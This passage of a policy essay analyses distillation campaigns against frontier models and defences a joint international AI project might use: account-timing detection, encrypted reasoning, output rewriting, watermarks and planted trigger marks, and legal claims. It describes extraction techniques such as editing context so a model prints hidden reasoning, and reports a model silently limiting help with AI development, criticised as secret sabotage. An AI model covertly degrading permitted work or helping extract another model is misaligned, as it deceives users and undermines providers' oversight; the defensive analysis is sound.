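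Once some accounts in a distillation campaign are known, timing can help find the others. In the fingerprinting study, Khilar used only the times when each request arrived and its answer ended. Software that divides work among many accounts leaves patterns in those times. Starting from a known fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the remaining ones above unrelated accounts 92% to 100% of the time within 20 minutes, for several common kinds of software. It was much worse at finding campaigns when no member account was known.

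Both methods have serious limits. In the study of questions, planted accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts the monitor examined. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. A campaign that relays real users' questions may also leave nothing to detect in the text.

Monitoring can still reduce a leak that it fails to detect. Khilar trained a small student on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from each type of campaign. The most conspicuous campaign raised the student's score on school mathematics problems by 10.4 points, while the most effective campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4. Having to resemble ordinary traffic made each exchange less useful, so a student would need more of them. The experiment used only one tiny student and one subject, so it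 can't show how large this effect would be for a frontier developer.

### Honest users who look like distillers

Companies testing a model and developers distilling it both send thousands of similar questions on one subject, often through several accounts. When Khilar had harmless groups run a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. A joint project would have many users running such tests, because member governments would want to test the model they were paying for.

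Better software can't fully solve this. Suppose honest groups that behave exactly like a campaign appear in a share *π* of weeks, and the provider will tolerate false alarms in a share *α* of weeks. Khilar shows that no test can then catch the campaign more than *α*/*π* of the time. If *π* is 20% and *α* is 1%, the provider will catch at most 5% of such campaigns. To catch more, it needs evidence that distinguishes campaigns from honest groups, such as who the users are or what they do with the answers.

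When distillers are rare, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Anthropic's October figures, which Khilar also cites, put the false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that is the share of honest accounts flagged, a service with a million honest accounts would wrongly flag up to 1,000. With 1,000 wrong flags and every distiller caught, 78% of flags would be right if there were 3,500 distilling accounts, but only 9% if there were 100.

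Appeals can correct some errors. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of every kind, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. About 0.1% of the bans were reversed, but the share of mistaken bans could be higher because an honest user may open an account elsewhere instead of appealing. A ministry that relies on a joint project may have no other provider, and banning it by mistake would be a diplomatic incident. The project would probably have to investigate before cutting off a member, which would give a distiller inside that member more than two hours to collect outputs.

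Investigators have to look at the traffic, and Anthropic's September report shows how much a provider can see. Anthropic found surveillance footage from cameras outside Chinese military sites and working passwords for a Russian government database among the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded to Claude. A foreign ministry reading this would wonder what a joint project's staff could learn from the ministry's own requests.

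The timing analysis in the fingerprinting study reveals less about users because it doesn't need the text of their requests. A project could monitor timing for everyone and open the text only after an alarm, with approval from an official of the member state concerned. But timing shows only that accounts share software, and Khilar found that a legitimate company spreading its work over several accounts looked exactly like a campaign. If such companies outnumbered campaigns ten to one, about one alarm in eleven would point to a real campaign. The study therefore recommends starting from an alarm about the content of requests, so the project would still have to read some of them or have an automatic classifier do so.

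### Why providers pool what they know

A developer that distils Claude, GPT and Gemini leaves part of the evidence with each provider. If one provider identifies some of the developer's accounts and shares their payment details or network addresses, another can use them to start its own search. Knowing some of the accounts helps a provider find the rest. In the query-monitoring study, Khilar could recover 96% to 100% of a campaign's accounts when given 30% of them, although the test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

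Sharing also matters because distillers can change targets. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It says Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because Zhipu judged their safeguards weaker. If only one provider improves its defences, the campaign may move to a competitor.

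Anthropic already shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. In April the White House planned to tell American companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, ASIS International reported. But competitors who exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law. According to RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic asked Congress to clarify the rules. The agencies' September advisory called for wider sharing, but SecureWorld points out it didn't say who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would have.

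### A provider with state-issued identities

A rate limit high enough for a large ministry to do its work would not stop a laboratory from hiding its collection among the ministry's requests. If a ministry in a member state had 1,000 staff who each sent the project's model 50 exchanges a day, its ordinary traffic would be 50,000 exchanges a day. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest in Anthropic's February report, totaled 150,000 exchanges, which equals three days of that traffic. A laboratory that added 1,000 exchanges a day would increase the ministry's traffic by 2%. It would pass 10,000, the number of transcripts at which Anthropic considers an attack can succeed, in ten days and reach 150,000 in five months.

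Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would take the whole ministry 576 days, or fully occupy 13 such ministries for 45 days. If the project capped each member state's total as well as each person's, a campaign of that size would exhaust the cap or cause a visible jump in the state's traffic. The cap per state matters because a government could issue more identities than it has staff, but a distiller can't create a new member state. Such caps can therefore make the second premise false for skills that take tens of millions of exchanges to copy, but not for skills that take only ten thousand.

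They would also work less well for the public. Suppose a member state gave a million citizens one account each, tied to a national identity card. If 1% of them let a reseller use their account for 64 exchanges a day, the reseller would have 640,000 exchanges a day, all under genuine identities. That is the average pace Anthropic alleged for Alibaba in June. The state would have to make renting out an account risky enough that few people did it, which is a matter for national law.

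A single provider has advantages over competing firms. If it ran the model only on its own servers, all the exchanges would be in one log, and it could compare accounts from different countries without needing competitors' data or raising antitrust questions. It could refuse to work through resellers. It would also have less reason than a private firm to tolerate a suspicious customer who pays well, unless the members expected profits.

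The project would lose much of the benefit of a single traffic log if each member ran its own copy of the model or sold access through national companies, since each would then hold its own log. A single provider also couldn't see what a distiller was collecting from private American models, so it would still want information from the companies that run them. Strict checks deter distillers mainly when a similar model is easier to reach. If the project achieved the large lead Forethought hopes for, it would have the only model worth the effort of getting past the checks, and distillers would pay more for an identity that passed them.

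### Users who sell their logs

None of these limits stops a user from selling saved conversations. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on exchanges with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through other companies' applications or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them, perhaps without many of them knowing. A project could reduce the risk from such intermediaries, which hold thousands of users' logs, by serving people directly or by allowing only applications that submit to audits of what they store.

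A single provider could also trace some sales of conversations by buying a sample and looking up which accounts had received those answers. If most of the answers had passed through one application, the project would know whom to cut off. A firm can do the same for its own model but might find only a disposable email address, whereas a project with verified identities would learn the name of a responsible person or ministry.

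To trace sales, the project would have to keep a record of its answers for as long as somebody might sell them, and ministries would object to that. It could instead store a short numerical fingerprint of each answer and delete the text. The simplest fingerprints match only exact copies, so a seller could defeat them by changing a few words. Fingerprints that tolerate changes would reveal more about the original answer. With either kind, the buyer would already have the conversations by the time the project found the source, and the project could only prevent that source from supplying more.

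## Hiding, altering and marking what the model returns

If a distiller gets some answers despite limits on accounts and traffic, the provider can still control what those answers contain. It can withhold the part a student learns most from, which is usually the reasoning. It can return text that serves the user but makes poor training material. Or it can mark the answers so that it can later recognise a model trained on them. The first two measures raise *N*, the number of exchanges a student needs, but marking leaves it unchanged.

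### Keeping the reasoning back

OpenAI and Anthropic already show customers summaries of their models' reasoning. But long tasks also require Claude to have its full earlier reasoning, which the customer's software has to send back through Anthropic's API with every request. Anthropic encrypts this reasoning so that Claude can use it without the customer seeing it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, each response includes the reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks". The customer's software returns these with the earlier messages, the list of tools and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions.

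Encryption alone didn't keep the reasoning secret, because a customer could edit the earlier conversation so that Claude printed it. Anthropic calls this a common technique in large distillation campaigns. The API now checks that each block of encrypted reasoning comes back with the context that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. The rule covers every API account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November. It covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, because Anthropic saw the highest concentration of abuse among new accounts.

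On most of these models, a thinking block also works only for the account that created it or for a linked account in the same organisation. If Anthropic bans a distiller's account, the distiller can't continue the saved transcripts from a new account.

For honest developers, this mainly means more engineering work. An agent on a long task eventually fills the space a model has for text, so many developers' programs replace the older turns with a summary. That edit now causes an error, as does adding a reminder to an earlier turn or changing the tools halfway through. Anthropic offers its own ways to summarize older turns and change tools, both still in beta. Developers can also let the API drop the affected blocks, but Claude then continues without the reasoning in them and may produce many more tokens, which the developer has to pay for. People who use Claude's own apps don't need to change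 anything.

Anthropic gives no figures for how much the rules reduce distillation. The rules should matter most for skills that a student learns from intermediate steps, such as mathematics. A coding agent's transcript still shows which files it opened, what it changed and which tests it ran, and a student can learn from those actions without the reasoning between them. A distiller can also ask the teacher to explain a finished answer.

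A joint project would find it harder than Anthropic does to hide its models' reasoning traces from everybody. A member state's safety institute would probably want to read them, since a model's reasoning can reveal a plan that its answer conceals. The project could let inspectors read them on its own premises, so that the traces never leave in bulk.

### Making answers poor training material

The fine-tuning loss doesn't distinguish good reasoning from bad, so a student that imitates bad text well will have a low training loss and still fail its tests. Anti-distillation defences that alter outputs rely on this.

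Savani and colleagues introduced antidistillation sampling in 2025. The provider picks a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student, and a loss *L* that measures how badly the proxy does on some test task. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, the method estimates whether training on each candidate token *t* would raise *L*. The teacher then draws the token from altered probabilities:

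*P*(*t*) ∝ exp(log *p*(*t*) / *τ* + *λ*Δₜ)

Here *p*(*t*) is the teacher's own probability for the token, *τ* is the temperature, Δₜ is the estimate, and *λ* sets how strongly it counts. With *λ* at zero, the teacher writes normally. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give the estimate as an inner product:

Δₜ = ⟨∇ log *q*(*t*), ∇*L*⟩

The first gradient is the direction in which training on *t* would push the proxy's weights, and the second is the direction that raises *L* fastest. If they point the same way, the token is harmful to learn from, and the provider makes the teacher more likely to write it. Comparing gradients for every token would be slow, so the provider keeps two copies of the proxy, one shifted slightly towards a higher *L*, and compares the probabilities they give each token.

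Tokens that make the student less accurate also make the teacher less accurate. *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The teacher's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.7%, so users would have received about three times as many wrong answers. The text also contained stray tokens and grammatical errors. Libon and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, with about a 40% loss of accuracy in the student for a 20% loss in the teacher. No hospital or ministry would accept such a loss in the model it uses just to hinder distillation.

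Later methods let the teacher finish its answer normally and then alter the explanation. In February 2026, Ma and colleagues introduced trace rewriting, in which a second model is instructed to make the teacher's reasoning less useful for training while keeping it correct and coherent. They had another model improve the instruction by proposing new wordings, and they scored each wording by how much it lowered the average accuracy of a set of proxy students compared with training on the original text. Students trained on text rewritten with the best instruction scored below 20% on both GSM8K and the harder MATH test.

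The teacher's own accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. The rewriter had 120 billion parameters and the teacher had 7 billion. A frontier provider such as a joint project shouldn't expect the same gain, because it would have no stronger model to correct its best one. A weaker rewriter might even introduce errors.

Answer-then-Edit, from July 2026, rewrites the teacher's reasoning in stages. A small model reduces the reasoning to a list of abstract steps and the dependencies between them. A simple program merges neighbouring steps into larger blocks. The teacher then turns the blocks back into prose, with instructions to write densely and formally and to leave out the intermediate derivations. The method puts the original final answer at the end, so the answer's accuracy can't change. The table gives the percentage of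 GSM8K problems that each model solved in tests by Li and colleagues. DOGe, another method from 2025, retrains the teacher's last layer so that its outputs differ from what small students would predict.

| Defence | Teacher | Llama-3.2-3B student | Qwen2.5-1.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 66.3% | 74.2% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 71.7% | 28.4% | 38.9% |
| DOGe | 91.8% | 61.9% | 72.8% |
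| Answer-then-Edit | 90.7% | 19.0% | 11.2% |

When Li and colleagues removed stages one at a time, the skeleton alone brought the Llama student down to 44.3%. That drop is almost half the total effect, and it comes from withholding detail rather than degrading what is returned. The dense wording accounted for most of the remaining effect.

The user still gets the right answer, but with a worse explanation. The method borrows from cognitive load theory, which describes how confusing teaching materials overload learners, and deliberately makes explanations confusing in the same ways. When a chatbot graded the edited text for naturalness, the score dropped by no more than 6.2%. But text that reads naturally can still be useless to an engineer looking for the step where a calculation went wrong. Editing also roughly doubles the processing each answer needs.

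Both rewriting methods work only when the explanation can be separated from the answer. If a user asks for a computer program, the program is the answer, and making it hard to learn from would make it a worse program. The experiments covered mathematics and exam questions but not coding agents, whose output was most of what the accused developers collected.

Providers have begun to alter their models' outputs. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code revealed two such measures. One summarises the reasoning between the agent's tool calls. The other silently adds definitions of tools that don't exist, presumably so that a student model trained on the transcripts would learn false information about what it can do.

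### How strong a distiller the tests assume

A defence can look strong because the researchers tested it against a weak distiller. Libon and colleagues found that almost every evaluation, including those of antidistillation sampling, DOGe and trace rewriting, assumed a distiller who sends each prompt once, collects the text and fine-tunes a student on it without further effort. They propose stating these assumptions as a triple (*Q*, *D*, *P*). *Q* and *D* are the distiller's limits on queries and distinct prompts, and *P*, the interface profile, describes what the API accepts, what the provider does to the output and what the user gets back. The triple sets no limit on what the distiller does on its own computers, because the provider can't restrict that.

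They then retested antidistillation sampling with the original problems, models and training method, changing only a few assumptions about the distiller. Whether the defence appeared to work depended on which distiller they assumed. Even a distiller with no more requests or access than in the original study gained significantly more from the defended answers than that study had suggested. They also cite Allouah and colleagues, who found these defences much less effective against a student model that adapts to them. Image-classifier defences and jailbreak filters have likewise passed their first tests and then failed against attackers who knew about them.

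Trace rewriting may hold up better. Ma and colleagues tried two countermeasures a distiller might use, and both made the student worse. More capable students also lost more accuracy than weaker ones, which would help defenders if it held for larger models. But the students had no more than 3 billion parameters, and people who invent a defence are seldom the best at attacking it. The accused companies probably put more effort into getting around defences. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures".

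A distiller can also keep the answers it has collected until somebody publishes a better way to use them, and the provider cannot add a better defence to answers it has already sent. Libon and colleagues warn that an overrated defence could do more harm than having none, because policymakers would rely on it and neglect stronger protection. Policymakers would make this mistake if they agreed a treaty that allowed wide access because of an anti-distillation defence, unless independent testers had first attacked the defence with a realistic budget.

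### Marks that survive into the student

A watermark can make the student recognisable to the provider without making it worse. The usual scheme divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token is generated. A secret key and the last few tokens determine the split, so it looks random to anyone without the key. The teacher then slightly favours green tokens. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's text picks up a weaker version of this preference.

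To test a suspect model, the provider gives it many pieces of text and checks how often its next token would be green. If the weights are public, the provider can read the probabilities directly. Otherwise it asks the model for one token after each text. An innocent model's choices have nothing to do with the secret key, so its green share should be close to *γ*, the fraction of the vocabulary that is green. If the provider observes a higher share *g* over *n* texts, Xu and colleagues show that the probability of getting a result at least that high by chance is at most

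*p* = exp(−2*n*(*g* − *γ*)²)

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the suspect model picks from that half 52% of the time. Over 1,000 texts, *p* is 0.45, which is no evidence. Over 10,000 texts, it is about 0.0003. Even a faint trace can therefore become convincing if the provider can query the suspect model often enough.

Favouring green tokens makes the teacher's writing worse, since the scheme gives an absurd green word the same push as a sensible one. Antidistillation fingerprinting, the method of Xu and colleagues, adapts the mathematics of antidistillation sampling to choose the push more carefully. For each token *t*, the push is proportional to

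Δₜ = *q*ₜ × (1 − *G*) if *t* is green, and −*q*ₜ × *G* if it is red

where *q*ₜ is a proxy's probability for the token and *G* is the total probability of all green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "so" 60% and "then" 40%, and "so" is green. Then "so" goes up by 0.24 and "then" goes down by 0.24. The word "zebra" hardly moves even if it is green, because the proxy gives it almost no probability. The push is concentrated on tokens that a student is likely to learn.

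At equal teacher accuracy on GSM8K, the new method lowered *p* from 0.09 to 0.01. It also beat the older scheme on dialogue and programming. A *p* of 0.01 is still too weak to support an accusation against a state's laboratory, because a project that tested a hundred innocent models could expect up to one false match at that level. More test texts would strengthen a real signal.

Ma and colleagues used their rewriting method to plant a secret association instead. They chose a trigger and a target, wrote the pair into a tenth of the reasoning traces, and later checked whether the student completed the trigger with the target. With five test questions, they detected an 8-billion-parameter Llama student every time and a 3-billion-parameter one 55% of the time, which rose to 99% with twenty questions. The false alarm rate was between zero and 2% in batches of 100 trials. Zero in 100 trials is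 compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and every batch used the same model that had not been trained on the marked traces, so the rate for other models is uncertain. Three attempts to remove the mark failed and reduced the student's accuracy.

A conversational habit can also serve as a mark. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) used hidden instructions to make a teacher end its answers with a follow-up question. In a first test, a student trained on these answers ended 99.6% of its own with a question mark, compared with 5.1% for a student trained on ordinary answers. They then trained 63 students from three model families on the outputs of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Students picked up the habit at 88.9% of the teacher's rate in the Gemma family, 80.9% in OLMo and 45.2% in Qwen. The habit was still detectable when only about a fifth of the training answers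 ended with a follow-up question. Twenty people who rated the conversations noticed almost no difference in quality.

A provider can check for a conversational mark with only ordinary access to the suspect model, but many chatbots already ask follow-up questions. Yang and colleagues kept this from confusing their results by choosing student models that had not yet learned any assistant behaviors. A real suspect would be a finished product with behaviors of its own, so a match would be much weaker evidence unless the mark were more unusual than a follow-up question.

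Better-prepared distillers can weaken watermarks, as they can the other defences. Even a perfect test would show only that a model had trained on marked text, not how its developer got that text. A match alone would not prove misconduct, because the developer might have used fraudulent accounts, bought saved conversations, or collected web pages where honest users had published marked answers.

### The silent limits on Claude Fable 5

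Anthropic tried secretly altering answers in June 2026, but not to counter distillation. When it released Claude Fable 5, it told users that it would send requests it suspected of involving cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify them each time. Suspected distillers therefore still got answers, but from a less capable model.

A fourth restriction appeared only in the model's 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the passage, which covers requests for help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models. Fable would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness without telling users, by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected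 this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Lambert, who called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research while hampering everyone else's.

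*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes a more practical objection, that users can't report a filter's mistakes if they can't see them. When a visible filter blocks users by mistake, they complain, and the company can use the complaints to improve it. A silent filter can stay inaccurate or gradually expand without anyone outside noticing. Safety researchers whose work resembled ordinary AI development couldn't tell whether they were affected, and some hesitated to use Fable at all. The damage went well beyond 0.03% of requests, because anyone working near the subject had reason to suspect that the filter had caused a bad answer.

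Anthropic gave in by the next day. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it explained that it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find out what triggers it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time to build, while an invisible one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said it would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. One researcher soon reported being switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a published paper.

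### Could a joint project alter answers in secret?

Three months later, the US agencies advised companies to alter their answers to suspected distillers, which is roughly what Anthropic had just stopped doing to AI developers. According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggest shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of argument, and variations in style. They advise against telling the account holder, who could then switch to another route. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the advice concerns requests a provider is highly confident are malicious.

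The case for secrecy is stronger here than in the Fable episode. Somebody who opened an account under a false name to collect training data has no obvious claim to the provider's best answer, and a notice would mainly help them. The suggested changes also don't include giving false answers, although shallower reasoning will sometimes produce one. But the advice depends on identifying distillers correctly, and honest companies that test a model can look like them. SecureWorld notes that now that the advice is public, any heavy user may wonder whether their answers have been downgraded.

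Secretly altering the model's answers would cause more trouble for a joint project than for a company, because the project's customers would also be its owners. Suppose a member's health ministry got a poor answer about a drug trial. The project could deny interfering, but the ministry couldn't check, and if the rules permitted secret interference, it would have little reason to believe the denial. The operator could also favour some members over others. In Forethought's plan the United States holds 52% of the votes, and the other founders would be unlikely to accept a power that the largest member might secretly use on them.

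The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes. For a company, that is a small group, but in a joint project every member government would be an evaluator, and one of them might be sheltering the distiller.

A project could still adopt a public rule and keep secret only the individual cases in which it applies the rule. The members would vote on what triggers an alteration and which kinds are allowed, excluding any that make an answer wrong. An inspector answerable to all of them would see every case, and the project would notify the account holder after a fixed period. Such a rule might be acceptable for accounts that outsiders open under false identities. For a member's own ministries and laboratories, openly switching them to a weaker model would be safer, because it reduces what a distiller can learn and lets an honest user who is flagged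 by mistake complain the same day.

Marking would be much easier to agree on, because the project could apply it to every answer, announce this, and keep only the key secret. It could also give each member state its own key. If a suspect model then used one key's green tokens unusually often, the project would know which member's answers had reached it, though the threshold for *p* should be nine times smaller because the project would be testing nine keys. A distiller who mixed answers from several members would leave a fainter trace of each.

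## Terms of service, national law and treaty duties

Recognising a student model helps a provider only if the provider can then act against the model's developer. A lawsuit or sanction requires the developer to have broken a rule, and for distillation that rule is usually in the provider's own terms of service.

### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's consumer terms for its Claude apps and commercial terms for its API both forbid customers to use Claude to build rival products, including training "competing AI models", or to help anyone else do so, according to Variant's *License to Distill*. Variant is an investment firm that wants smaller developers to be able to distil frontier models, so it has a stake in the issue, but its analysis covers the weak points on both sides.

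Other clauses control access. Consumers must give correct account details and may not share their logins or bypass Anthropic's protective measures. API customers may not resell the service without approval and are responsible for all activity on their accounts.

The ban does not cover all distillation. A hospital that used Claude's answers to train a small model for sorting its own letters would presumably not be competing with Anthropic. Anthropic also assigns the customer whatever rights exist in the outputs, so the customer owns the text but has promised not to use it to train a competing model.

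OpenAI also forbids customers to train competing models on its outputs. Moonshot publishes its weights, and its licence for Kimi K3 protects its income from the model more than its technical lead. According to Variant, a company that sells access to K3 needs a separate deal once it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in twelve months, and very large products must display K3's name.

### Four claims a provider could bring

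Breach of contract is the obvious claim, since courts routinely enforce terms that a customer accepts by clicking a button. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a developer buys saved conversations from a data vendor, Anthropic can sue the vendor for breach, but can hold the developer liable only by showing that the two acted together.

Even against a direct customer, a provider's contract claim can fail if the harm it alleges comes from copying. In 2024 a federal court in California dismissed a contract claim by X, the social network, against Bright Data, a company that had collected and sold X users' posts. The harm X alleged came from the copying and sale of the posts, and the court held that federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, private terms that try to regulate copying in the same way. When Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting posts in breach of Reddit's terms,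 Anthropic likewise argued that the claims were really about copyright. A federal judge disagreed in March 2026 and returned the case to a state court, where Anthropic raised the argument again.

Courts are more reluctant to override a contract negotiated by two well-advised parties than standard terms offered to the public. A joint project that negotiated terms with each ministry and company would therefore have a stronger contract claim than Anthropic has against an anonymous subscriber. It could also require each customer to impose the same restrictions on its own users.

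Copyright binds everyone, so it would cover a buyer who never agreed to the terms of service. The hardest part of a claim would be identifying a protected work. The US Copyright Office holds that AI-generated material without a human author has no copyright. The weights are probably unprotected too, because a training process sets them, and the distiller never copies them anyway. Most of the training data belongs to people outside the project.

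If a court did find a protected work, the distiller would plead fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying for a new purpose. The best precedent against that defence is *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, in which a company trained a rival legal search tool on summaries from the Westlaw database. An appeals court ruled on 29 September 2026 that this was not fair use, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. But people, not a model, had written those summaries, and the court distinguished the tool from generative AI.

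A trade-secret claim against a distiller is difficult because the secret is hard to identify. In a case of ordinary theft, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential files, some of them on the design of Google's AI chips, as Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026) reports. A distiller, by contrast, sees only answers that the provider sells to anyone who pays. The provider would have to argue that answers collected in bulk stand in for the secret weights and methods behind them, and Variant notes that no court has accepted this.

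Showing that the distiller used improper means is easier, because the federal statute counts misrepresentation among them. In *Compulife v. Newman*, an appeals court found improper means where bots had collected millions of insurance quotes, even though anyone could look up a single quote. But those quotes came from a database that was itself a secret, whereas a model generates each answer on request. The reasoning that Anthropic encrypts might qualify for protection more easily than the answers, because the company tries to keep it from every customer.

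The last claim relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law. The Supreme Court has held that misusing authorized access does not violate the Act, so a customer who sells conversations is probably not liable under it, but someone who returns under a false name after a ban probably is. The provider must also prove at least $5,000 in losses, and courts disagree about what counts. Some accept the cost of investigating the intrusion, while others require harm to the computers themselves, which a distiller who pays for each request does not cause.

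| Claim | Hardest element to prove | Against a banned developer using false accounts | Against a buyer of saved conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | An agreement, and damage that copyright law doesn't govern | Strong | Weak |
| Copyright | A protected work | Weak | Weak |
| Trade secrets | A secret that the answers reveal | Uncertain | Weaker still |
| Unauthorised access | $5,000 of the right kind of loss | Fairly strong | Very weak |

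The provider's best claims are against developers who lied to get access. Most of the companies that Anthropic accuses of this are in China, where an American judgment is hard to enforce. Variant expects engineering, lobbying and business decisions, rather than lawsuits, to settle the matter.

### May a provider forbid its customers to compete?

A company can generally refuse to deal with a rival. A condition of sale that bars every buyer from competing with the seller is more suspect under competition law, because it is an agreement and can restrain a whole market. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn*, customers alleged that LinkedIn offered access to its API only to companies that promised not to build competing products. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2024, but no court has yet decided whether such conditions are illegal. An American court would ask whether the restriction harms competition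 in a defined market more than it helps.

Anthropic can defend its ban on distillation by pointing out that developers can download capable models from other laboratories. A joint project could not make this argument if it had the monopoly on AGI that Forethought hopes for. Its members could pass laws exempting it from competition rules, but they would then be protecting a monopoly from their own companies, which would ask for something in return, such as regulated prices or an expiry date on the project's ban.

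The case for the restriction is that nobody will pay for research that rivals can copy cheaply. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, fears China could stay six to twelve months behind and distil American models for 5% to 10% of the spending. He expects China to overtake the United States once American investment falters. This is a politician's estimate, and it omits what a developer must spend on its own base model and reinforcement learning. But developers would still have an incentive to distil even if the true share were several times larger.

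Many people also find the prohibition unfair, because AI companies trained on books and web pages without asking the authors and now forbid others to train on their models' output. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company successfully defended its training on authors' books as fair use, though it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated copies. Johnson notes that American AI companies still face several lawsuits from media organisations and artists. The inconsistency also creates a legal risk for AI companies, because any argument that narrowed fair use for distillers would help the authors suing them.

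The two cases differ in that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, while few people ask a chatbot for a summary when they would otherwise have bought the novel. The distinction is less convincing for news sites, whose readers may well settle for the summary. The unfairness is a reason to doubt the ban on training, but it does not excuse stolen keys or invented customers.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that the United States should impose sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not restrict distillation itself. Every AI laboratory uses the technique, he writes, and a ban would protect two or three leading companies from competition. He also thinks a ban would be unenforceable, since any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. For a joint project, however, a rule against fraud would not cover a ministry that obtains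 answers through genuine accounts and passes them to a national laboratory.

The fairness complaint would be stronger against a publicly funded project, because governments would be taking their citizens' writing to train a model, taxing them to pay for it, and then forbidding their countries' companies to train models on its answers.

### What the United States has done

The main American bill is the House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It targets the "model extraction attack", meaning the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also get round access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit training on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and timing of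 requests, their focus on particular skills, coordination between accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule.

Within 180 days of enactment, the State Department would have to determine who has carried out such attacks and who supplied the accounts. It would publish the attackers' names. A committee of export officials would vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to listed firms. The president could also choose to freeze offenders' assets.

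The details of the introduced text matter for anyone who would copy it:

- The third condition makes a breach of private terms sufficient, even for a customer who used a real name and paid the bill. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports the objection that companies can change such terms whenever they like, and a proposal to require deliberate account fraud together with systematic extraction. Critics also want a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list.
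- The bill protects only models whose owner is a "United States person". A model belonging to a European project would get nothing from it.
- Any foreign developer that attempts an extraction attack becomes an "entity of concern", so a company in an allied country could end up on the list.
- All three conditions describe "querying". A developer that only buys saved conversations does not query the model, and may fall outside the definition.
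- The vote on the Entity List would cover only attacks after the first assessment. Asset freezes could reach earlier conduct, including the campaigns that Anthropic has already reported.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April, by 43 votes to 0 according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

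Harrigan and George Whitesides, a Democrat, announced a milder bill in October, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson points out that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. An agreed definition might be the most useful part of the bill for a joint project, whose members would need one too.

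Two other proposals would penalise the resulting models instead of the collection of answers. The China FIREWALL Act of 2026 (H.R. 10670), introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models or software built on them (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would make the Defense Department ban models from a list of Chinese companies and any model substantially derived from those models, including by distillation. Both were still proposals in mid-October. Members of a joint project could similarly refuse to buy models distilled from the project's own.

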